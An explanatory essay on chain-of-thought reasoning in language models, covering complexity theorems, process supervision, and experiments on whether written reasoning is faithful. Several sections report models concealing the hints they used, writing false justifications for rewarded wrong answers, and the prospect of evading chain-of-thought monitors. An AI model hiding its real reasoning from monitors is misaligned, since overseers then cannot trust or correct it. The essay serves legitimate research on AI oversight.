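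The instruction lowered accuracy on a set of questions about everyday knowledge, from 68.8% to 64.6%. One question asked where a well-used toy car is likely to be. The model reasoned that the car would be in a child's room and that a child's room is in a house, so it chose "house", but the expected answer was "child's room". On a set of yes-or-no questions, the score rose from 12.7% to 54.8%, but most of that gain came from how the researchers asked for the final answer. With a plainer request, the model scored 54.3% without writing any steps. Switching to the plainer request hardly changed the gains in arithmetic.

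### Problems longer than the examples

A model that has learned a procedure should be able to apply it to longer inputs than those in its examples. Wei and colleagues tested this by giving models examples with two-word names, then asking them to join the last letters of the words in other names. The largest PaLM was almost perfect on names with two words, and scored 94.8% on three and 63.0% on four.

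In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) studied the question more closely. One of their tasks, which Graves had also used in 2016, was parity, or telling whether a string has an odd or even number of ones. They trained versions of LaMDA with 244 million to 64 billion parameters to answer directly for strings of 10 to 21 bits, then tested them on strings of up to 40 bits. Accuracy fell on the longer strings, and larger models did no better.

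The models seem to have learned a shortcut. In another version, every string had 30 bits and only the number of ones changed. A model trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones was right every time within that range and no better than chance outside it. Anil and colleagues inferred that it was counting all the ones at once and looking up the answer for each total, instead of going through the string and tracking whether the count so far was odd or even. Counting in parallel suits a transformer, but the model never learns the answers for totals it hasn't seen.

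The model still failed on longer strings when it was trained on a scratchpad, although having to write the running result after every bit should have prevented this. It made mistakes even in the early lines of the scratchpad, where it had been reliable on short strings. The researchers attributed most of these mistakes to the extra bits, which distracted the model from the one it needed. Nye and colleagues had reported some success with longer addition problems, so the benefit of a scratchpad evidently depends on the task.

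Prompting worked much better. Anil and colleagues presented parity as a story about a coin, in which each numbered sentence described a named person flipping the coin or leaving it alone. They prompted a 128-billion-parameter LaMDA with a few short examples that recorded heads or tails after every person. The model's accuracy was still well above chance with 20 people, whereas Wei and colleagues had tested at most four.

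The names and numbers may have helped by marking which sentence comes next, which a row of identical bits doesn't do. But they can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers trained the model on coin stories without examples in the prompt, it improved on short stories and got worse on long ones. Including examples during training fixed this for coins but not for a second task, tracing variables through small programs. Anil and colleagues suspected that the model was already competent at coin flips but had to learn the programming task from scratch.

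### Reasoning that people can check

Wei and colleagues designed their method to help models solve harder problems. They listed readable steps as one of its advantages, since the steps suggest how a model reached an answer and where it went wrong, but they wrote in an appendix that "interpretability is just a side effect". Some researchers concerned with AI safety saw this side effect as a reason to keep models reasoning in language even if another method came to work better.

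Stuhlmüller and Byun, of the research organisation Ought, made a broader version of this case in 2022. They contrasted two ways to train an AI system. Developers can supervise outcomes by adjusting the whole system until its final results score well, or they can supervise the process by dividing a task into steps that people understand and training the system to do each step properly. Engineers relied on process when they trusted the James Webb Space Telescope before its launch. They couldn't learn from a long series of earlier launches, but they understood the parts and the plan for deploying them.

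They had two arguments for supervising the process. First, some of the most important tasks provide no outcomes to learn from, or provide them too late. Nobody can train a system on thirty-year forecasts by waiting thirty years for each result. Second, even when outcomes can be measured, a capable system may find ways to score well without doing what people wanted, for example by interfering with the measurement. If people understand and approve each step, they depend less on the final score.

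Ought also explained why developers might not choose this approach. They can nearly always improve any one measure of a system's performance by taking its understandable parts and training them all together. This training changes what the parts do, and eventually nobody can interpret them separately. This had already happened in computer vision and language processing. Stuhlmüller and Byun thought that process-based systems might still be competitive, because such a system could reject changes that made it harder to understand. One reader was unconvinced and asked why the people running the system would insist on that under strong pressure to improve its results.

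AI safety researcher Tamera Lanham applied the idea to chains of thought in *Externalized reasoning oversight*, published in August 2022. She proposed making models reason in text and using that text to supervise them. A second program could read the reasoning as it appeared and look for signs of problems such as deception or a plan to gain power. If it found any, the developer could block the action. Someone who saw only the final output might discover the problem too late or not at all.

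For this to work, the text has to be faithful. Lanham wanted tests of faithfulness and suggested ways to build models that would pass them. One was to use fewer layers, so that the model has to do more of its work in the text. Another was to train a second network to guess the final answer from the model's activations while it was still reasoning, and to train the model to make those guesses fail. The model would then be less able to settle on an answer early and justify it afterwards.

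She was more wary of training a model to produce reasoning that people approve of, because the model could learn to make the text look acceptable without revealing its real reasons.

### The readable reason and the real one

Readers replying to Lanham's post raised the main objection straight away. People often decide something for one reason and then give themselves a more respectable one, even in private thought, and one reader asked what would stop a language model from doing the same. Lanham answered that good tests should detect written reasoning that doesn't cause the conclusion. Researchers can edit a chain of thought halfway through and see whether the answer changes, which they can't do with a person's thoughts. Another reader doubted that such tests could ever be complete. To be sure that the text contained all the reasoning, researchers would also have to understand the activations,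 and if they could do that, they would hardly need the text.

Another reply accepted that the text might be faithful at first but questioned whether it would stay readable. Many decisions are easier to make than to explain, so a model that must explain itself in plain language is at a disadvantage. Rewarding it for correct conclusions encourages it to pack more into each token than a human writer would, and its words can drift away from their ordinary meanings. This was a prediction in 2022, when few large models had been trained this way.

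Wei and colleagues wrote that a full account of the computation behind an answer remained an open question. There was little evidence on whether models rely on what they write until July 2023, when Lanham and others at Anthropic published experiments in *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. They reported that models sometimes ignore their written reasoning, depending on the task and the size of the model.

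## 2023–2024: What written steps make computable

In 2022 Wei and colleagues found that a model's answers improved when it wrote out steps, but not when it wrote rows of dots. They had tested only particular models, so a better-trained one might have managed without the steps. Over the next two years theorists studied what a transformer could do with the best possible parameters (weights). They proved that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems that suit a shallow, highly parallel circuit, however well it is trained. They also proved that a transformer that can write enough steps first can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time.

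It is harder to show that a particular problem needs written steps. For the standard example, tracking five cups as they swap places, the usual argument still depends on an unproved conjecture.

### Five cups

Five cups, labeled A to E, stand in a row, and someone makes a series of swaps, two cups at a time. A model can work out the final order by writing down the order after each swap.

| Places swapped | Order afterwards |
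|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 2 and 5 | C E A D B |
| 3 and 4 | C E D A B |
| 1 and 2 | E C D A B |
| 2 and 4 | E A D C B |

To write a line, the model needs only the line above and the next swap. Five cups have 120 possible orders and 10 possible swaps, so the model has to know the results of just 1,200 combinations and keep its place in the list. The thousandth line is no harder than the first. A model that answers at once has to work out the last line from the list of swaps without writing the lines in between.

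He and colleagues trained small transformers, most of them with four layers, on a closely related task. Each input token was one of the 60 rearrangements of five items that an even number of swaps can produce, and the model had to give the combined result of 8 to 128 of them. Models that learned to write the running result after every rearrangement answered correctly at every length. When the researchers erased the written results before the model answered, accuracy fell to 1 in 60, the same as guessing. Models trained to answer directly did well on short sequences, but their accuracy dropped sharply on longer ones. Those with more layers stayed accurate on longer sequences than those with fewer. Some models learned to write fewer results than there were rearrangements, and none of those solved the task.

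### Circuits of fixed depth

The theorems compare a transformer to a Boolean circuit, a network of gates that each turn some zeros and ones into a single zero or one. The depth of a circuit is the longest path from an input to the output. Two classes of problem matter here, and *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) gives the standard definitions:

- AC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates. An AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs. The number of gates may grow with the input length *n*, but only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power such as *n*² or *n*³.
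- TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. These let a circuit count in a few layers, however long the input is.

A forward pass resembles such a circuit. It has a fixed number of layers, and attention can average over every position in the text at once, much as a majority gate combines all its inputs. Shortly before they studied written steps, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that everything a fixed transformer computes in one pass lies in TC0. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results about transformers without a chain of thought place them inside this class.

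The theorem needs an assumption about precision, because a network that computed with infinitely precise numbers could store unlimited information in one of them. Merrill and Sabharwal let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the text's length, which is just enough to identify a position in the text (about 20 bits for a million tokens). *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* instead keeps the number of bits constant and rounds after every operation, as real hardware does with 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. Under this stricter assumption, a single pass can't count reliably in very long texts and can compute only functions in AC0.

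A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem takes a separate circuit for every input length *n*. If nothing connects these circuits, each can have different answers built in, including answers to questions that no computer program can settle. Theorists therefore often require uniformity, which means that one simple program can generate the whole family of circuits. In the strict version that *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* uses, a machine must be able to identify any gate, and check whether two gates are connected, in time proportional to log *n*. The exact set of problems that written steps can be proved to solve depends on whether the theorem assumes uniformity.

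### Why nobody expects an immediate answer to work

A circuit can track the cups without going through the swaps one at a time. Two swaps in a row are equivalent to a single rearrangement, which the circuit can work out without knowing where the cups started. It can combine the first swap with the second while it combines the third with the fourth, then keep combining the results in pairs until one rearrangement is left. For a thousand swaps, this takes ten rounds.

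The number of rounds grows with the length of the list, from ten here to twenty for a million swaps. The problem is therefore in a class called NC1, whose circuits have a depth proportional to log *n* and gates with at most two inputs. Everything in TC0 is also in NC1, but no one knows whether everything in NC1 is also in TC0.

David Barrington proved in the 1980s that a list of moves on five cups can imitate any circuit in NC1. Suppose X and Y are two series of moves, and we perform X, then Y, then undo X, then undo Y. If either series is empty, the other cancels out and the cups return to their original order. They end up in a new order only if both X and Y moved something, so the combined series works like an AND gate. It can also serve as the X of a larger series. With five cups, well-chosen moves let this nesting continue to any depth, while with four or fewer everything cancels after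 a few levels. A TC0 circuit family that could track five cups through move lists of every length would therefore make TC0 and NC1 equal.

Almost no complexity theorist believes that TC0 and NC1 are equal, but nobody has proved that they differ. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) called the separation a fundamental open problem in January 2026. AI systems settled several famous problems in the field that autumn, so it could have been proved since. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science as of October 7, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, but none has a title that refers to TC0 and NC1. In November Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the claim that P ≠ NP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow,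 explains that algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones and that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes. Proofs about what circuits can't do are still at an early stage. In December Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reported the first proof that a non-trivial problem needs a Boolean circuit whose size grows faster than its input. As of early December 2026, the separation still appears to be a conjecture.

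With fixed precision, the limit can be proved. Let every 1 in a string of bits stand for a swap of the first two cups and every 0 for no move. The final order then shows whether the number of ones is odd or even, which is the parity problem from the last section. Mathematicians showed in the 1980s that parity is outside AC0, so tracking cups is too. But the same argument works with only two cups, so it shows that the model's numbers are too small to keep count and shows little about whether the work has to be done in sequence.

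Neither version gives the length at which a real model must fail. If a model used five layers for each round of combining, it could do 12 rounds with 60 layers, enough for 4,096 swaps in one pass. The conjecture allows this, because it rules out only a single fixed-depth model that works for every length. The model would still have to learn the method in training, and the small models of He and colleagues failed at much shorter lengths, though they also had far fewer layers.

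Some problems seem to have no such shortcut. One is repeated squaring, which means squaring a number, keeping the remainder after division by some large N, and repeating. If N is the product of two big primes you don't know, the only known way to get the thousandth result is to do about a thousand squarings in turn. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers* (Li et al.) reports training transformers on repeated squaring, on rearrangements like the cups, and on working out the output of a given circuit. The models needed only a few layers when they wrote out steps, but without steps they needed many layers or failed completely. Squaring is probably the better example of why steps matter in practice, and the cups are the better example for proofs.

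### How much each extra step buys

In October 2023, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power grows with the number of tokens it may write before answering. Their table of results looks roughly like this, for an input of *n* tokens:

| Tokens written first | What some transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
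| None | Only problems in TC0 | Whether most of the bits are ones |
| Proportional to log *n* | Little or nothing more | None known |
| Proportional to *n* | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in one reading | The order of the five cups |
| Proportional to *n*² | Also, finding whether a route exists | Getting between two towns on one-way roads |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P | Solving systems of linear equations |

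P is the class of problems a computer can solve in time that grows polynomially with the size of the input. Theorists use it as a rough stand-in for "solvable in practice".

The result comes from squeezing the transformer between two ordinary computers. Write CoT(*t*) for the problems that some transformer can solve with *t* written tokens, and TIME(*t*) for those that a Turing machine can solve in about *t* steps. (A Turing machine is a very simple computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time.) Then, ignoring logarithmic factors on the right,

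TIME(*t*) ⊆ CoT(*t*) ⊆ TIME(*t*² + *n*²).

The right side holds because a computer can run the transformer in that amount of time. So a model cannot solve, in polynomially many tokens, a problem that no computer can solve in polynomial time. The left side means that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine using one token per step. If *t* can be any polynomial, the outer two classes both become P, so the middle one must be P as well. Merrill and Sabharwal note that this was the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class.

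The proof of the left side gives the transformer's method. Each token records what the machine did in one step: its new internal state, the symbol it wrote, and whether it moved left or right. To take the next step, the transformer has to know which symbol is under the machine now, which no single token records directly. It first adds up the earlier moves to find the machine's current place on the tape. Then it finds the last time the machine was there and reads the symbol the machine wrote.

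The lookup is awkward because attention computes averages, not sums. If the machine is at place 3 after 12 steps, the transformer gets 3/12, and if the machine returns to place 3 after 20 steps, the transformer gets 3/20, but the two values need to match. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by keeping a second number alongside the first, 1/12 in one case and 1/20 in the other. The pairs (3/12, 1/12) and (3/20, 1/20) are arrows of different lengths that point in the same direction. Layer normalisation, an operation transformers already contain, rescales a list of numbers to a standard size. This makes the two arrows identical, so an exact match becomes easy to find.

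This transformer is slightly idealised. Its attention weights certain positions exactly equally and ignores the rest, whereas real attention always spreads a little weight elsewhere. A position can't attend to itself, and layer normalisation can act on a chosen part of the activations. Only the construction needs these changes, and the upper limits hold with or without them. The changes seem mild to me compared with the assumption that somebody has found the right weights.

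Li and colleagues reached a similar result by another route. Their transformer evaluates a circuit by writing the value of each gate in turn, so *T* tokens are enough for a circuit with *T* gates. It needs only fixed precision, but the lists of numbers inside it must get longer with the logarithm of the input length. Because their transformer can differ for each input length, polynomially many steps let it solve every problem in P/poly, a class larger than P. The extra problems are solvable only because the designer can hide an answer in the circuit for each length, and real models aren't redesigned for each length. Merrill and Sabharwal use one transformer for all lengths and get exactly P.

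Merrill and Sabharwal had proved only that a logarithmic number of steps (the second row of the table) doesn't add much, and could name no problem where it would help. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves that it adds nothing beyond TC0. If a model writes ten tokens from a vocabulary of two, it can write only 1,024 different texts. A circuit can check all of them in parallel and accept if any is a valid chain that ends in "yes", which adds just two layers of gates. The number of possible texts grows only polynomially with the length of the input.

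This is not advice about real models. With the vocabulary of Gemma 3 1B, ten tokens can form 2¹⁸⁰ different texts. In the theorem, that is an acceptable number of cases to check in parallel, but no machine could check them all, so ten tokens of working may help a real model a good deal. The top end of the table has the opposite problem. For a 10,000-token question, *n*² steps come to 100 million tokens, and Merrill and Sabharwal themselves say that a polynomial number of passes through a large model is likely to be impractical.

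### Dots that help

Wei and colleagues' row of dots made the computation wider but no deeper, and it did not help their model. Extra width can help with some problems, though, such as 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. A list of 12 numbers contains 220 groups of three, and each can be checked independently. A small transformer may not be able to run all the checks at the positions of the 12 numbers, and dots give it more positions to use.

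In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained small transformers on two artificial tasks, one of them a version of 3SUM. The models solved both when they could write a row of dots before answering, but not when they had to answer immediately. Question-and-answer pairs weren't enough to teach the models to use the dots, so the researchers had to supply detailed training on the intermediate work.

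Goyal and colleagues had tried something similar with ordinary language tasks in *Think Before You Speak* (2023). They added a pause token to the vocabulary and put several copies after each question, so that the model processed extra positions before answering. A model with a billion parameters improved on eight of nine tasks when both its original training on general text and its later training on the task included pauses. The biggest gain, 18 percentage points, was on finding the answer to a question in a passage. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the model gained one point. This is roughly the pattern to expect if pauses add parallel computation but no sequential steps, although a model of this size solved few GSM8K problems anyway, so I wouldn't put much weight on the comparison.

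Dots can therefore raise a model towards the limit of TC0 but never past it. He et al. prove a general form of this. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it. If you replace any transformer's chain of thought with something that doesn't depend on what it wrote, such as dots or a repeat of the question, its accuracy can't exceed that ceiling, however it was trained. If the conjecture about TC0 holds, the ceiling for their version of the cups problem is no better than guessing on long sequences.

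A trained model can do useful work while writing only a row of dots, and someone monitoring it by reading its text will learn nothing about that work. But the work has to be parallel, such as checking many options at once.

### Parity, and why steps are easier to learn

The results above concern whether a model has any setting of its weights that solves a problem. Training also has to find those weights, and written steps may help with that even when a model could solve the problem without them.

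Parity is a good example because it isn't hard to compute. A circuit in TC0 can count the ones and check whether the total is odd. Li and colleagues found that even a transformer with a single layer could learn it. (With fixed precision this must fail eventually, but only when the string is very long.)

In a slightly harder version of the problem, the parity depends on only 20 of 40 bits, and the model has to learn which 20 from example strings and their answers. There are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 bits out of 40. Training normally handles this many possibilities by gradual improvement, because a nearly right guess does a little better than a bad one and the model can move in that direction.

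Parity gives no such hint. If a model has found 19 of the 20 bits and uses their parity, its answer is wrong whenever the missing bit is 1, which is half the time. A model that has found none of the right bits is also wrong half the time. Any two different choices of bits give answers that agree on exactly half of all strings, so every wrong guess looks equally bad. Linear algebra could find the 20 bits from a few dozen examples, but training by small adjustments has almost no information about which adjustments would help.

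Suppose instead that the training examples show the running parity after each relevant bit, each on its own line. Comparing a line with the one before it gives the value of a single bit, which could be any of 40. The right candidate matches that value in every example, while a wrong one matches in about half. At worst the model has to check 40 candidates for each of 20 lines, or 800 in all, and it can learn each line separately.

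The same thing happens with the cups. A written solution to a problem with 100 swaps contains 100 examples of how one swap changes the order. The final answer alone gives only one example of how a list of 100 swaps changes it, and there are 10¹⁰⁰ such lists.

However, somebody has to supply the lines. If a model trains on only questions and final answers, every wrong guess at the hidden bits again looks equally bad. The model might do better if some of its training problems are short enough to solve by luck. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* proves that rewarding a transformer for right answers can lead it to reason in steps, but only with the right data. A model that has learned the steps may still not apply them to longer problems, as Anil and colleagues found with parity.

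### What the theorems leave open

The positive results all show that some set of weights solves the problem. They don't imply that training will find those weights, or that a model that has mostly found them will be reliable. Even rare mistakes add up over a long chain, and in the cups example one wrong line usually makes every line after it wrong.

The negative results apply to actual models, since no trained model can do what is impossible for every setting of the weights. They bear on a worry from the last section, that a written chain of thought might be a plausible story added to a conclusion the model reached some other way. On a task above the ceiling, the chain can't be only that, because He and colleagues prove that no shallow computation could produce it, even approximately, so its tokens must build on one another. The theorems don't rule out an added story on a task the model can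 do in one pass.

Nor do any of the theorems require the steps to be in a human language. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, did prove that ordinary notation is enough for some mathematics. Their transformers have a fixed size, and they evaluate arithmetic expressions and solve equations by writing the kind of derivation found in a textbook, for example

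(3 + 4) × (9 − 2 × 3) = 7 × (9 − 2 × 3) = 7 × (9 − 6) = 7 × 3 = 21.

So a model can get the benefit while writing legible steps, at least on these problems. But the transformer that Li and colleagues construct writes a string of zeros and ones, one digit for each gate, and Merrill and Sabharwal's writes the moves of a Turing machine. For the cups, a model could number the 120 orders arbitrarily and write "87, 12, 55" where the table above has letters. It would be just as accurate, and if each order in the table takes five tokens, it would use a fifth as many.

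## 2023–2025: Testing whether the text is the computation

If a model can do a task in a single forward pass, the theorems allow it to write an explanation that played no part in the answer. Only experiments can show how often real models do this. Still, by 2025 many researchers were treating the text as an account of how the model reached its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that of 1,000 recent papers that built chains of thought into a model or dataset, 244 also presented them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did so.

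Nobody can yet read a model's activations well enough to compare them line by line with the text it writes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists this as a key limitation of its experiments. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, by changing the question or the text and seeing what happens to the answer.

### Planting a cue

Turpin and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), planted cues in prompts that should have had no bearing on the answer, such as making (A) the correct option in every example. If this pattern leads a model to choose (A) for a new question, a complete account of its reasoning would mention the pattern. As Lanham and colleagues describe the result, the answers followed the bias in the examples, while the chains of thought justified them in other ways. The essay *the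 case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains the inference. The questions are much alike apart from the cue, and none of the chains of thought mention it, so if the answers change with the cue, the text leaves out part of what determined them. The method needs no access to activations, but it can detect only the influences that researchers think to plant.

### Cutting, spoiling and rewording the steps

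In 2022 Lanham had suggested editing a chain of thought partway through to see whether the answer changes. She and her colleagues at Anthropic did this with a 175-billion-parameter chat assistant and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut the text off after each sentence and made the model answer from what was left. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In a third, a model that hadn't seen the question reworded the opening sentences, which should lower accuracy if the exact wording carries hidden information.

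In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The task is to find the share of the population that has at least four. The model's working originally gave 0.24 × 0.3 = 7.2%, which was one of the options. When the 24% in the working was changed to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%. It had followed the altered working, although the correct figure was still in the question.

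The table gives the results for all eight sets. The values in the last two columns would be 0 if the change never affected the answer, and are higher the more often it did.

| Questions | Correct without steps | Correct with steps | Effect of cutting | Effect of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
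| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the algebra problems, which Ling and colleagues collected in 2017, writing the steps changed the answer more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 10% on the three sets of science questions. The model could answer most of the science questions without the steps, but it still wrote a few sentences of explanation. Oddly, the steps had the second-largest effect on answers to the logic questions but hardly improved accuracy, so written steps can evidently change a model's answers without making them more accurate.

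Both tests can wrongly suggest that a model didn't use its text. A model that gives the same answer from half the text may still have used the other half when it was available, and had a second way to reach the answer without it. A model that notices a planted mistake and corrects it also keeps its answer, and the test counts this as ignoring the text.

Rewording the steps barely changed accuracy on nearly every question set, so the benefit probably didn't come from a code hidden in the phrasing. The researchers also repeated Wei and colleagues' experiment with dots. For each question, they used up to as many filler tokens as there were tokens in the longest of 100 chains of thought. This fixed one weakness of the 2022 version, but the dots still didn't improve accuracy. The model still hadn't been trained to use them.

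Larger models depended less on their written steps. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing steps more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. The researchers then controlled difficulty by using sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. Answers with and without steps agreed more often in larger models and, at any given model size, on easier sums. Some of that agreement occurs only because a better model is right both times, but the results do show that a stronger model can do without steps that a weaker one needs.

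### Hints for reasoning models

The texts in these experiments averaged about four sentences. Reasoning models write far more, and Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, another was made-up metadata that included the answer, and a third was a statement that the model had gained unauthorized access to the system, along with the answer. After checking that the models used the hints, the researchers looked for any mention of them in the chain of thought. On average, Claude mentioned the hints 25% of the time and R1 did so 39% of the time.

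For the group of hints that included the unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The texts that omitted the hints were substantially longer on average, so the models weren't leaving them out to save space. The models also mentioned the hints less often when the question was harder. This is compatible with the idea that hard tasks force a model to reason in its text, because an easy hint makes a hard question easy by letting the model just copy a letter.

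Anthropic also tried to raise the rates by training Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems and rewarding correct results. The rates rose at first, by 63% on one evaluation and 41% on another in relative terms, but then levelled off at 28% and 20%. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in most setups they mentioned the hint in less than 2% of cases. They often wrote an argument for the wrong answer instead.

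### 36 + 59

Experiments with hints show that something is missing from the text, but they don't show what the model computed. In March 2025 Anthropic researchers traced part of a computation directly in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. They broke down the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku into features, which are patterns that respond to something a person can describe, and traced which features strengthen which others as the model produces a token. To see what a feature does in arithmetic, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded which sums activated the feature.

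For 36 + 59, they found two paths that run side by side.

| | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| What the features detect | A number near 36 and a number near 60 | A number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 |
| What those features lead to | A sum near 92 | A sum ending in 5 |

The model combines the two results and writes 95. The estimate can be rough because numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate between 90 and 100 is closer to 95 than to 85 or 105. The path for the last digit uses features that work like a lookup table, much as many people have memorised that 6 + 9 is 15.

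A pupil adding in columns writes the 5, carries the 1, and adds it to 3 + 5 to get 9. The traced circuit uses the estimate instead of a carry, because a sum near 92 can't be 85. The pupil also has to finish the ones before the tens, whereas the model can work on both paths at once, which suits a network with a lot of parallel computation and limited depth.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the 95 in this longer exchange and found the same two paths. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model may have learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own method for doing them in its activations.

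An experiment with academic references supports the traced circuit. The feature for adding 6 and 9 also became active when the model predicted the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. However, Anthropic warns that the method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, so it could miss a carry. Dalton's classifier could read carries from the activations of a different model.

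The model gave its account of how it added 36 and 59 only when asked, after it had answered, so the account isn't a chain of thought. But it does weaken the comparison between a model's working and a pupil's. A teacher who sees a correct column sum can usually assume that the pupil added in columns, whereas a language model's column sum may reflect only the explanations in its training text.

The comparison is more accurate when a model needs the written lines to finish the sum. In Nye and colleagues' scratchpad, for example, a written 1 serves as the carried 1. Even there, the model does the small sums between the lines by whatever method it learned in training.

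### Answers that arrive before the steps end

A model can also write its steps before the answer and still not need them. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in R1 and in GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. They used three methods to predict the model's final answer from many points in its chain of thought. A small trained classifier, called a probe, read the activations up to that point. A prompt made the model answer at once, as in Lanham's experiments. A separate language model read the text so far and named the option the model had settled on, if any. If the first two methods predict the final answer long before the third does, the model is still writing towards a conclusion that its activations already contain.

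This happened often on MMLU, where most questions test recall. In 215 of 522 responses from R1, the probe assigned at least 90% probability to the final answer from the first step to the last. One question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe assigned more than 90% probability to option B before the reasoning began, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times.

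On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, all three predictions instead began near chance and generally improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured how far the probe's rate of improvement differed from the reader's. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged behind its activations on the hard questions too.

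A probe can find information that a model doesn't use, which may explain Dalton's results with carries. Here the forced answers were also accurate early on, so the model could evidently use what the probe found. Stopping R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence preserved 97% of its performance on MMLU and cut token use by 68%. Some of the later text still reflected genuine reasoning, since the model reconsidered or went back on a step about twice as often in responses where the probe was less confident.

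In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested three smaller models trained on R1's output on math problems in 11 languages. They cut off each chain of thought at regular intervals and asked for a numerical answer. On grade-school problems in English, French and Chinese, the largest model answered about 20% correctly before writing any steps.

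A model that answers early may simply be copying a number it has already written. To discount such cases, the researchers calculated

score = ∫₀¹ *a*(*r*) × (1 − *g*(*r*)) d*r*.

Here *a*(*r*) is the share of problems that the model gets right from the first fraction *r* of the text, and *g*(*r*) is the share of those for which that part of the text already contains the answer. Suppose the model solves 60% of the problems from half the text, and the answer already appears in a quarter of those cases. The value at *r* = 0.5 is 0.6 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.45.

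In English, the largest model scored 0.53 on the grade-school problems and 0.06 on competition problems. In Swahili, it scored 0.30 and 0.00. Part of the drop reflects the difficulty of the competition problems, which the model seldom solved from partial text at all. But among its correct early answers in English, the share it gave before the answer appeared in the text also fell, from about 70% to about a third.

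The models might have memorised some of the grade-school problems, so Liu and colleagues edited the ones each model could solve without steps. When they changed one number in the English versions, the largest model still gave the old answer to 32% of them. About a tenth of all the edits did not change the correct answer, so memory accounts for somewhat less than 32%. When they reworded the problems without changing the meaning, the model still solved 81% within ten attempts. The model seems to have remembered some answers and worked out most of them.

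The researchers also converted the activations at each layer into token predictions, which a model normally does only after the last layer. The rank of the correct answer changed from layer to layer in much the same way in every language, which suggests that the models use a shared method across languages.

Even so, the score probably overstates the amount of hidden work, because an answer counts as unwritten until the final number appears. Half a chain of thought could contain every intermediate result except the last sum. An early answer can also be visible in the text. Nemotron-32B, a model trained by reinforcement learning, often wrote the correct answer within the first fifth of its steps and then went on checking it.

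### Hints that need working out

Most of these failures come from tasks that the model could do without written steps. Anthropic acknowledged this about its own experiments and suggested that a model might not be able to avoid mentioning its real reasoning on a harder task. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues tested that idea in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They distinguished between a chain of thought that rationalises an answer and one that computes it. A model can write anything in a rationalisation, because the answer doesn't depend on it. If the model needs the text to compute the answer, the text has to include the intermediate results.

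Emmons and colleagues gave Google's Gemini models simple and complex hints. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot (2026) repeated the experiment on 11 models. A complex hint might give the answer as the letter at position (X + D) mod 4, counting from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so their sum is 26. Dividing 26 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, so the hint points to C.

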